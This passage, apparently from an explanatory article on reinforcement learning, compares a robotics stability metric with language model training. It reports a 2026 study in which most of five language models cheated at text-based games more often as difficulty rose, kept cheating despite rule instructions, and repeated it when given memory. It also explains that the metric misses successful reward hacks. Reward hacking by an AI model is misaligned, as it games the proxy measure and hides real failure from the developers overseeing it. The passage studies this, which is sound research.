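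The networks are also far larger. The model Hoy and colleagues studied has about 400,000 times as many weights as Lee and Yoon's Walker2d policy. It had modest losses when its weights drifted a long way at random, but its accuracy fell quickly when they moved the weights slightly too far in the direction of GRPO's update. Tolerance of random noise may therefore be a poor predictor of how well a model will tolerate its next update.

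No published study appears to have measured the LTP of a language model, though it should be feasible for a small one. Ackermann and colleagues report that generating a batch takes 7.4 seconds. At that speed, testing 1,000 updates would take about four hours, with one batch generated to compute each update and another to test the result.

The failures also differ, because a robot falls when it cannot carry out its gait, while a model that hacks a reward succeeds at a strategy that earns reward. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) studied reward hacking in text-based games with five recent models. Most cheated more often as the games became harder, and instructions to obey the rules reduced cheating but did not end it. Models that kept a memory between games tended to cheat again once they had started.

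The LTP counts a fall because it lowers the return, but it can miss a successful hack, which keeps the proxy reward high. A model that hacks after every possible update could therefore have an LTP of zero. To detect that failure, developers would have to measure the true reward after each update, and they use a proxy because they usually cannot do so.
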